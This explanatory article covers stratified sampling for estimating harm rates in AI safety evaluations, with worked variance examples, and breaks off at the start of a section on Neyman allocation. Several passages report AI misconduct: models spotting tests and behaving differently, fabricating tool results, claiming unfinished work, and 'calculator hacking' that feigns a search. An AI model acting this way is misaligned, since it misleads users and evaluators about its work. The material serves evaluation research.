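# Stratified Sampling by Category for Estimating Harm Rates in AI Safety Evaluations

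## What a harm rate is and how sampling estimates it

Stratified sampling is a method from survey statistics for estimating an average over a large population from a small sample. The statistician divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and combines the results, weighting each by the size of its group. In AI safety evaluation, the population is requests to an AI system, and the strata are categories of request, such as fraud or weapons. The average being estimated is the harm rate, the share of the system's responses that count as harmful. Evaluators sample because judging a response reliably usually requires a human reviewer, and human review is slow and expensive.

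Suppose an evaluator has a list of 40,000 harmful requests in nine categories. The model can answer all of them overnight, but the reviewers have time to label only 900 answers. The evaluator has to decide which 900 to label, and then how much they can infer from those labels about the rest.

### The quantity to estimate

A harm rate is the share of responses that a stated rule classifies as harmful, for a stated distribution of prompts. The target distribution is the one the evaluator wants the reported rate to apply to. It might be every request that users will send next month, or only the harmful ones. The evaluator can't sample requests that haven't been sent yet, so they draw from a sampling frame, which is an existing list or stream of prompts. Here, the sampling frame is the list of 40,000 prompts.

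The sampling frame rarely matches the target population exactly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations, which are about as close to the target as a frame can get. But it excludes temporary chats, enterprise and employee traffic, API requests, and all conversations with file attachments, so its estimates best fit the conversations that remain.

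Each prompt in the sampling frame belongs to exactly one category (or stratum), which the evaluator assigns before seeing the response. A category's weight is its share of the target distribution, so the weights add up to 1.

An evaluator can also choose the list itself as the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The confidence interval is wider for the second estimate because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. The same reasoning applies to harm rates.

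Let $h = 1$ if the scoring rule classes a response as harmful and $h = 0$ if not. The harm rate is the expected value of $h$ when a prompt is drawn from the target distribution and a response to it is sampled from the model. It depends on the model, the prompts, the scoring rule and the procedure for sampling responses.

In a harm rate, "the model" includes the setup it runs in, such as its system prompt. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the API without them.

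The measured harm rate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions for labelling responses. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing moved the tested models' rates by 10.8 percentage points on average.

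Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word fragment, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The 74% is a share of requests, whereas a harm rate, as used here, is the share of responses that are harmful. The greedy figure is also a poor guide to deployment, because a request that draws a harmful response one time in ten when sampled randomly will usually count as harmless under greedy decoding.

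A harm rate of 3% means little on its own, and comparing it with another laboratory's 5% is even less informative. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer are based on comparing attack success rates (the harm rate's counterpart in adversarial testing) that do not measure the same thing.

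### Estimating the rate from a simple random sample

In simple random sampling, the most basic design, the evaluator draws 900 prompts from the whole frame with equal probability and without regard to category, takes one response to each, and reports the share of responses that are harmful, $\hat p$. We assume for now that the frame matches the target.

Variance and bias describe how a sampling procedure would perform if the evaluator repeated it many times with fresh draws. Variance measures how widely the estimates would spread. Bias is the difference between their average and the true harm rate, and a procedure is unbiased if that difference is zero. Labeling more samples reduces variance but not bias, so a large sample from a biased procedure gives a precise but wrong estimate.

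The variance of $\hat p$ follows from a short calculation. Write $p$ for the true rate. A single label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so its average is $p$, and its variance is the average squared distance from $p$:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent labels add, so the sum of $n$ labels has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves

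$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every evaluation score and gives the usual 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the reviewers find 90 harmful responses among the 900. Then $\hat p$ is 10%, the estimated variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 / 900 = 0.0001$, the standard error is 1 percentage point, and the interval runs from about 8% to 12%. If the evaluator repeated the sampling and review many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Reporting intervals is worth the effort. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically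 significant.

Miller separates the variance of a single label, $p(1-p)$, into two parts, one from which prompts the evaluator draws and one from which response the model gives to each prompt. A harm rate of 10% could mean that every prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response, or that a tenth of the prompts always produce one and the rest never do. The variance is 0.09 in both cases, but running the same prompt again gives new information only in the first.

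The size of the frame does not appear in the formula. If the frame is much larger than the sample, 900 labels estimate the harm rate as precisely for a hundred million prompts as for a hundred thousand. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field from Statistics Canada, reports that survey statisticians had recognised this by the 1930s.

An interval of plus or minus 2 points describes only sampling noise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for reasoning from a test to deployment: a sample large enough to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent the deployment distribution, and behaviour that generalizes beyond the test items. The standard error concerns only the first requirement, so it would not reflect the 24-point swing in DeepSeek V3's rate.

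### Why rare harms are hard to measure

As harm becomes rarer the standard error falls, which looks like good news. But the rate itself falls faster. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by the rate:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

For small $p$, the relative standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of harmful responses in the sample. The relative precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of harmful responses, and a sample of 900 labeled responses may contain very few.

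| True harm rate | Harmful responses expected in 900 | Standard error (points) | Relative error | Labels needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.00 | 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.33 | 33% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.11 | 105% | 99,900 |

If the true rate were 0.1%, about four in ten evaluations would find no harmful responses. The interval formula above would then give a width of zero, even though the estimate is still uncertain.

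Even very low harm rates matter at scale. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. Measuring such a rate to within 10% by simple random sampling would take around 100 million labels. Kahn and Mann (1957) pointed out in *Monte Carlo* that cutting the standard error tenfold by adding trials takes a hundred times as many trials, which is why more efficient sampling designs are of interest.

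### The stratified estimate

In a stratified design the evaluator fixes in advance how many prompts to draw from each category, estimates each category's harm rate separately, and adds the results up by weight. With $W_k$ for the weight of category $k$ and $\hat p_k$ for the harmful share among the responses sampled from it, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \sum_k W_k \hat p_k.$$

Suppose the target distribution is 80% fraud prompts and 20% weapons prompts. To examine weapons more closely, the evaluator labels 600 fraud responses and 300 weapons responses, and finds 30 and 90 harmful ones, respectively. The category rates are 5% and 30%, and the stratified estimate is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$. Pooling the labels without weights would give 120 out of 900, or 13.3%. The pooled estimate is biased because weapons prompts make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the target,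 and adding more labels in the same proportions would not remove the bias.

The weighted sum is unbiased because the harmful share of each category's sample, on average, equals that category's harm rate, and the weights used to combine these shares are fixed. Botev and Ridder give the general form of this argument in *Variance Reduction*.

Stratifying also fixes the number of prompts from each category, which removes one source of random variation in the estimate. A simple random sample of 900 would contain 180 weapons prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A sample with 204 of them would raise the expected estimate to about 10.7% through its composition alone. Fixing the counts reduces variation more when the category rates differ more.

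The estimate and its standard error rest on four assumptions:

1. The evaluator knows the category weights. If weapons in truth made up 30% of requests, the rate in the example would be 12.5%, and no amount of labelling would reveal the mistake.
2. Within each category the evaluator draws prompts at random, and every category with any weight gets some draws.
3. Draws are independent, within categories and between them. The variance of the estimate is then the sum of $W_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$ over the categories, where $n_k$ is the number of labels in category $k$.
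4. The population does not react to being sampled. Drawing and testing one prompt changes neither the other prompts nor the model's response to them.

Wrong weights and hand-picked prompts bias the estimate. If the evaluator builds prompts in several categories from one template, the results are dependent, and the stated standard error can be too small even when the estimate is unbiased. The method also assumes a passive population, one that does not adapt. That assumption held for the census records on which statisticians developed the method, but it is doubtful for people trying to get harmful answers out of a model, since they rephrase after a refusal.

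### Where the methods come from

The case for stratified random sampling goes back to *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934). At the time, many statisticians considered random sampling and purposive selection, the deliberate choice of units that look typical, equally respectable. Neyman's main example against purposive selection was a sample of Italy's 1921 census records. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani needed to keep a sample of the records, and chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics matched the nation's. The sample matched on those averages, but often matched poorly on other characteristics and worse on whole distributions.

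Neyman also objected that the accuracy of a purposive sample depends on hypotheses about the population that nobody can check without a much larger inquiry. Gini and Galvani's sample had this problem, and so does a "representative" set of prompts that an evaluator assembles by hand. Random draws within strata, by contrast, allow a statement of accuracy whatever the population looks like. Neyman's paper introduced the term "confidence interval" for such a statement.

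Before Neyman, Arthur Bowley had worked out the theory of stratified sampling for samples that give each stratum its proportional share. Neyman dropped that restriction and derived the best way to divide a fixed sample among the strata. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that Alexander Tchuprow had published the same result in 1923, unknown to Neyman.

Control variates developed separately, in computer simulation. A control variate is an easily measured quantity that is correlated with a harder one and has a known or well-estimated overall average. The difference between its average in a sample and its overall average can be used to correct the sample's estimate of the harder quantity. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017), in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, trace the idea to the early 1950s, when researchers were simulating nuclear reactions on the first digital computers,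 and cite a 1954 paper by Fieller and Hartley and a RAND report by Herman Kahn from the same year. In safety evaluation, the control variate is typically the verdict of a judge model, which labels responses quickly but makes errors.

The two traditions developed under different conditions for obtaining rare cases. Kahn and Mann joked that an experimenter who wants a green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes can produce one immediately in a simulation, while a farmer has to wait. A safety evaluator is somewhere in between because they can write any prompt on demand but can't decide how often users will send it.

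### One overall rate or a rate for each category

Estimating how often the model responds harmfully overall calls for a different sample than estimating how often it does so in each category. For example, one of the nine categories might carry 60% of the weight and the other eight 5% each, with a true harm rate of 10% in all of them.

If the evaluator divides the 900 labels in proportion to weight, the overall estimate has a standard error of 1 point. But each small category gets only 45 labels, which gives it a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval from roughly 1% to 19%. If every category gets 100 labels instead, each category's standard error is 3 points, but the overall standard error rises to about 1.8 points because the category with the most weight now gets only a ninth of the labels. Estimating each of the nine rates with a standard error of 1 point would take 8,100 labels.

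Kahn and Mann had the same problem in simulations of radiation shields, where a sampling design that measured penetration accurately measured reflection very poorly. They thought it could be better to run two separate calculations than to compromise on one design. They also warned that the choice of what to concentrate on is easy to get wrong because it comes early.

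## Choosing the prompts, the categories and their weights

Before drawing a sample, the evaluator has to choose a list of prompts to draw from, categories to sort them into, and a weight for each category. These choices determine which requests the reported harm rate describes.

### Real traffic, difficult prompts and benchmarks

The natural way to estimate how often a product's users get harmful responses is to sample conversations at random from its recent traffic. The estimate applies to future use only if people keep using the product in much the same way. Usually only the developer has records of this traffic, and harmful responses are so rare that reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

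Developers therefore also keep collections of difficult prompts. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include an evaluation called Challenging Prompts, which uses production conversations where earlier models responded badly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warns that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". Figures for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* show how large the difference is:

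| Type of harmful response | Rate on Challenging Prompts | Rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |

The rate for harassment is about 330 times as high on Challenging Prompts as in production, and the rate for sexual content is about 60 times as high, so no single correction factor converts one column into the other. The order of the categories by rate also differs between the columns.

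A collection of difficult prompts can show where a model is weak and whether a new version handles known problems better. It is less fair for comparing a new model with an old one, because the prompts were chosen partly based on where the old model failed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra on this set, which OpenAI says is expected given how the jailbreaks were written.

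The people who build a benchmark decide how much harmful content it contains. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for harmful responses, lists six English test sets whose unsafe share ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%. Those percentages reflect how people assembled the sets. The measured rate also depends on the scoring rule. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the ForbiddenQuestions prompts gave an unsafe rate of 97% under that benchmark's own scoring rule and between 12% and 45% under the rules of four other benchmarks. A benchmark result is therefore a rate for a particular list of prompts under a particular scoring rule. It is still useful for comparing models and for covering requests that rarely appear in traffic.

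Models can also recognise many benchmarks as tests, and may then behave differently. In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, Marcus Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

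### Forecasting harm rates from real conversations

Williams and colleagues study how well real traffic can predict a new model's behaviour before its release. They draw user turns uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, keep each conversation up to that turn, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model then checks the response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't. Because the researchers sample turns rather than whole conversations, a long conversation is more likely to be selected than a short one.

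The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but finalized them before looking at the production results. For the earlier models, they worked retrospectively.

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine categories of disallowed content also have a Challenging Prompts score, so the two methods can be compared over three changes of model, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

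Thirteen cases is a small sample, and one category, extremism, accounts for much of the gap. Challenging Prompts recorded no extremism failures for any of the models, so it predicted no change in all three extremism cases, which make up half of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. But extremism in production rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which shows that a small curated set can miss a large change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction of such larger changes right 84% of the time.

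Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat a simple rule, which assumes that each category keeps the previous model's production rate. The hypothesis failed, because the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score (p = 0.66). It was closer than the simple rule in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9, and an evaluator can't know beforehand which categories will change. The simulation also did better than rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

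The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a prediction of 11.0.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own production conversations. Any remaining gap between simulated and real rates then had to come from differences in the environment, such as how the tools behave. These differences turned out to be the main source of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's would have been about 2.5-fold, so the old conversations were a tolerable frame.

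That problem gets worse when the model works as an agent, because its tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to tell simulated transcripts from real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original transcript, the code and records of past tool calls, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

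Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so the study also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Old public conversations are of some use for estimating roughly how large a harm rate is, but less useful for ranking models.

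OpenAI now uses the method in its releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

A uniform sample of this kind needs no category weights, because each category of request appears about as often as users send it. However, it misses anything very rare. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour could reliably detect only those that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses, and Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for rarer ones.

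### Usage, equal and severity weights

Once an evaluator fixes the number of prompts from each category, the weights have to come from somewhere. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 210 benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. They take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the frequency of each category from WildChat. Here are their figures for two older models, with every response that isn't a refusal counted as a failure:

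| | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests | 0.05% | 0.14% | 5.93% | 0.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus, failure rate | 2.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, failure rate | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 20.7% |

The overall rate depends on how one combines the category rates. To illustrate severity weights with invented numbers, suppose a self-harm failure counts 10 points, violence 5, hate 2 and sexual content 1.

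| Weights | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Usage | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| Severity | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Usage times severity | 24.1% | 19.6% |

Claude 3 Opus looks safer than Llama 3 8B under equal weights but less safe under usage weights, even though the category rates are the same. The order changes because sexual content makes up 86% of the requests in these four categories, and Opus refused fewer of those requests than Llama did. Weighting by usage can therefore change how models rank on the total. Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking, which is true within a single category, where every model's rate gets the same multiplier.

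Usage weights are right for estimating what users will encounter, but they are only as good as the usage data. People who accepted free access to GPT-4 in 2023 may have asked for different things than today's users do. Evaluations should also state the denominator of a harm rate. Opus's 28.9% is a share of requests in the four categories, which is about 2% of all requests.

Equal weights make the result depend on how the evaluator divides the categories, so they aren't neutral. If the evaluator split sexual content into two categories with the same failure rates, the equal-weight average would become 18.2% for Opus and 17.6% for Llama, and the ranking would reverse. An equal-weight average doesn't estimate how often failures occur, but it can still summarize performance across policy areas.

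An unweighted harm rate counts a rude joke the same as a bomb recipe. Severity weights address this, but they turn the rate into an index of concern rather than a share of responses, and the severity scale needs justifying. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and that 14 of those gave a principled justification. In their own test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, they worked with experts to convert four clinical levels into scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the second lowest.

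In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Despite the equal rates, the estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

Readers may reasonably want different weights, so it is best for evaluators to publish each category's rate along with the weights. Readers can then recompute the total with their own weights.

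### Why categories have to describe the prompt

A category of harmful output, such as "responses that help with fraud", can't serve as a stratum. The evaluator must know a stratum's weight and be able to draw a chosen number of prompts from it before labelling. The harm rate inside the fraud category is 100% by definition, and its weight is the share of responses that help with fraud, which the evaluation is supposed to estimate.

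Letting the response influence the category can distort the estimate even when the categories sound like types of prompt. In the earlier example, fraud had a weight of 80% and weapons had a weight of 20%. Reviewers found 30 harmful responses among 600 fraud prompts and 90 among 300 weapons prompts, which gave an estimate of 10%. Suppose that 15 of the harmful fraud responses mention weapons, and the reviewers move those prompts to the weapons category. The category rates become 15 out of 585 and 105 out of 315. The weighted estimate falls to 8.7% because the reviewers moved only harmful cases out of the category with the larger weight.

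The 20 categories in the deployment simulation study are output categories, and the study correctly grades every sampled response for all 20 and reports each rate as a share of the whole sample. Categories used this way may overlap. One response can count as both hate and harassment, so adding the 20 rates would not give the share of responses with any misbehaviour.

An automatic judge's verdicts can define strata only when the responses already exist and the judge has labelled all of them. The evaluator then knows the size of each stratum and can choose how many of its responses to send to human reviewers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a check of this kind, with up to 20 responses per method from the category that mattered most and as few as 3 from minor ones. Category weights then correct for the uneven sampling. Each response still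 gets its category before anyone sees the human label that the evaluator wants to average. But the strata describe one model's responses, so the evaluator would have to form them again for a new model.

A prompt's category can be a poor guide to whether the response is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but a judge model rated only 3.7% of the 41,944 responses harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.5% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also note in *TRACE*, a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, that unsafe prompts do not necessarily lead to unsafe responses.

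Stratification can still work when agreement is this low, because it needs only that harm rates differ between categories. Agreement measures whether the label "malicious" correctly predicts a harmful response, so it will be low whenever models refuse most malicious requests. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe, so the harm rate in that group was at most 7%. If the rate among benign prompts were close to zero, the two groups would make useful strata. The labels in this dataset were also inconsistent because some sources used "malicious" for harmful instructions and others for prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions.

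Prompts carry more information than those labels. Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers on the judge's verdicts and then ran them on the prompts alone. For four of the five classifiers, 46% to 49% of flagged cases had harmful responses, compared with 3.6% of cases overall.

Failures also differ from model to model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. The models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the failures of larger models might overlap more. If an evaluator designs categories around one model's failures and reuses them for another, the estimate stays unbiased but loses some precision. A sampling frame that consists only of one model's failures is a more serious problem, because it may omit prompts on which the second model fails.

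### Overlaps, leftovers and mistakes

Sorting prompts is messy work, and some mistakes matter much more than others.

A request for help forging an export licence for gun parts belongs to both fraud and weapons. If the evaluator lists such prompts under both, they get counted twice. If they make up 5% of requests, the category weights add up to 105%, and after rescaling, the overlapping prompts carry 9.5% of the weight instead of 5%. This biases the estimate unless their harm rate equals the overall rate. The evaluator can prevent this with a rule of precedence, such as putting anything that involves weapons under weapons, or by merging the categories. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" evaluations for GPT-5.6 because the two overlapped.

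Some prompts fit none of the named categories, and leaving them out changes the rate being estimated. If nine named categories cover 95% of requests and have a 10% harm rate, the overall rate could be anything from 9.5% to 14.5%, depending on the other 5%. Putting the remaining prompts in their own category and sampling from it removes this bias with few labels. Even in the worst case, 50 labels from a category with 5% of the weight contribute a standard error of only about 0.35 percentage points to the overall rate. A leftover category mixes very different requests, so its own rate is imprecise and hard to interpret, but this isn't a problem for estimating the overall rate.

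Misclassified prompts are common. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals in several languages, reused the categories from an existing sample. Of the 79 prompts in its "physical harm" category, 44 were about copyright. A harm rate calculated from all 79 would have mostly reflected copyright requests, but none of the 44 remained in the final analysis.

For the overall rate, what matters is whether the weights contain the same mistakes as the categories. Suppose a classifier puts a quarter of the weapons prompts under fraud. The fraud category now holds 85% of the frame and has a harm rate of 6.5%, while weapons holds 15% and stays at 30%. Weighting by those shares gives

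$$0.85 \times 6.47\% + 0.15 \times 30\% = 10\%,$$

which is still correct. The mistake only makes the categories less distinct, and so costs precision. But if the evaluator takes the weights from a careful outside survey that puts fraud at 80% and weapons at 20%, the estimate becomes 11.2%. Accurate weights make it worse here, because they no longer match the groups from which the prompts came. The safest course is to run the same classifier over both the frame and the data that supply the weights.

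Wrong weights cause bias in proportion to how much the category rates differ. If the evaluator uses $W'_k$ where the true weight is $W_k$, the bias is

$$\sum_k (W'_k - W_k)\,p_k.$$

The errors in the weights add up to zero, so they cause no bias if every category has the same harm rate. With two categories, the bias is the error in one weight times the difference between the two rates. Stratification helps most when harm rates differ widely between categories, but wrong weights also cause the most bias in that case.

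Random error in the weights is less of a worry. Suppose the evaluator estimates them by classifying $N$ randomly drawn prompts from the target, without labelling any responses. The estimate stays unbiased, and its variance grows by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k W_k (p_k - p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the overall harm rate. In the example the sum is 0.01. With known weights, the 900 labels give a standard error of 0.89 points. Estimating the weights from 1,000 classified prompts raises it to 0.94, and from 100 to 1.34. Classifying a few thousand prompts is cheap beside human review of responses, so this kind of error need not matter much. Usage that changes after the evaluator measured it is harder to deal with, because classifying more old prompts doesn't help.

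### When "stratified" only means balanced

Many safety evaluations describe their samples as stratified without producing a stratified estimate. For *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues divided the prompts of an existing benchmark into 18 groups by risk category and language, added two groups of safe prompts from WildChat, and drew 1% at random from each of the 20. They say they did this to cover every risk category in both languages. Drawing the same percentage from each group also preserves the source pool's proportions, but those depend on how many prompts each dataset happened to contain. In describing the sampling, they give no weights for a target population and no variance. Omitting these is reasonable because *TRACE* tests classifiers of harmful content, but the 45% of final responses labelled unsafe is not an estimate of any deployment's harm rate. Half of the models that wrote the responses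 had been deliberately modified to suppress refusals.

In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) measured how often attacks succeed against four models. For each type of attack, they drew 200 prompts from a benchmark of 21,000 harmful questions and divided them among six harm categories in proportion to the number of questions in each. The benchmark's builders therefore again chose the weights. The table of success rates for each model and attack has no intervals. Each category gets about 33 prompts on average. If an attack truly succeeded 10% of the time, the standard error for a category of that size would be about 5 points, too large to tell most categories apart.

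A balanced sample is a sensible way to make sure that every category appears, but the average of its pooled results is not generally a population rate. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect expressions of grievance in text, combines a random sample of sentences with extra samples that score high or low on a word list. It explains that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of high and low scorers "estimates no well-defined quantity", so it bases population claims on the random sample alone, or on a stratified sample reweighted to a stated population.

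*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) shows how much reweighting can change an estimate. It examines security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that people add to AI agents. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills included scripts, but the researchers made such skills 40% of their sample to see enough flaws in code. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Weighting each group by its real share lowered the figure to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automatic scan of the full collection had found.

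## Dividing the sample among categories and calculating the variance saved

After setting the categories and weights, the evaluator decides how many prompts to draw from each category. If they decide before seeing any labels and draw at least one prompt from every category, the stratified estimate is unbiased, and the division affects only its variance. A good division can cut the variance by a third or more without extra labels, but a bad one can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample.

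*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists GPT-5.4's unsafe rate on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in nine categories, from 21.0% for harassment to zero for extremism and for help with non-violent crime. For a realistic example, suppose these are the true harm rates, each category makes up a ninth of the target distribution, and the reviewers can label 900 responses. The overall harm rate is then 6.43%.

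### Proportional allocation

Write $\sigma_k$ for the standard deviation of a single label in category $k$, so that $\sigma_k^2 = p_k(1-p_k)$. The variance of the stratified estimate is the sum of $W_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k$ over the categories. Under proportional allocation each category's share of the sample equals its weight, so $n_k = nW_k$, and one factor of $W_k$ cancels:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{prop}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k\sigma_k^2.$$

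When each category's share of the sample matches its share of the population, the variance of the estimated harm rate is the average variance within categories, divided by $n$. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling techniques*, calls such samples self-weighting because the unweighted share of harmful responses in the sample equals the weighted estimate.

To compare this with simple random sampling, split the variance of a single label into two parts. Since $\sum_k W_kp_k = p$, the average variance within categories is $p - \sum_k W_kp_k^2$. The weighted average of the squared differences between the category rates and the overall rate is $\sum_k W_kp_k^2 - p^2$. Adding the two gives $p - p^2$, so

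$$p(1-p) = \sum_k W_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k W_k(p_k-p)^2.$$

The left side, divided by $n$, is the variance under simple random sampling. Proportional allocation therefore saves exactly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k(p_k-p)^2.$$

This is the part of the variance that comes from chance in how many prompts of each category enter a random sample.

In the example, the variance of a single label is $0.0643 \times 0.9357 = 0.0602$. Differences between categories account for 0.0050 of this, and proportional allocation removes that part, reducing the variance by 8.4%. The evaluator could therefore get the precision of 900 random labels from about 825. The saving is modest given how much the rates differ, but proportional allocation requires only the weights.

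### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation does not account for how much the labels vary within each category. In a category where 1.3% of responses are harmful, almost every label will be "harmless", so a few labels give a precise estimate. Harassment, where 21% are harmful, needs more labels for the same precision.

The best division follows from asking how much one more label would help. Adding a label to a category that already has $n_k$ of them lowers the variance by

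$$W_k^2\sigma_k^2\left(\frac{1}{n_k}-\frac{1}{n_k+1}\right) = \frac{W_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k(n_k+1)}.$$

If one more label would reduce the variance more in one category than in another, the evaluator can usually do better by moving a label from the second to the first. At the best division these reductions are therefore about equal, so $W_k\sigma_k/n_k$ is about the same in every category. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning labels one at a time, always to the category where the next label reduces the variance most, gives the best whole-number division for any budget.

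This is Neyman allocation:

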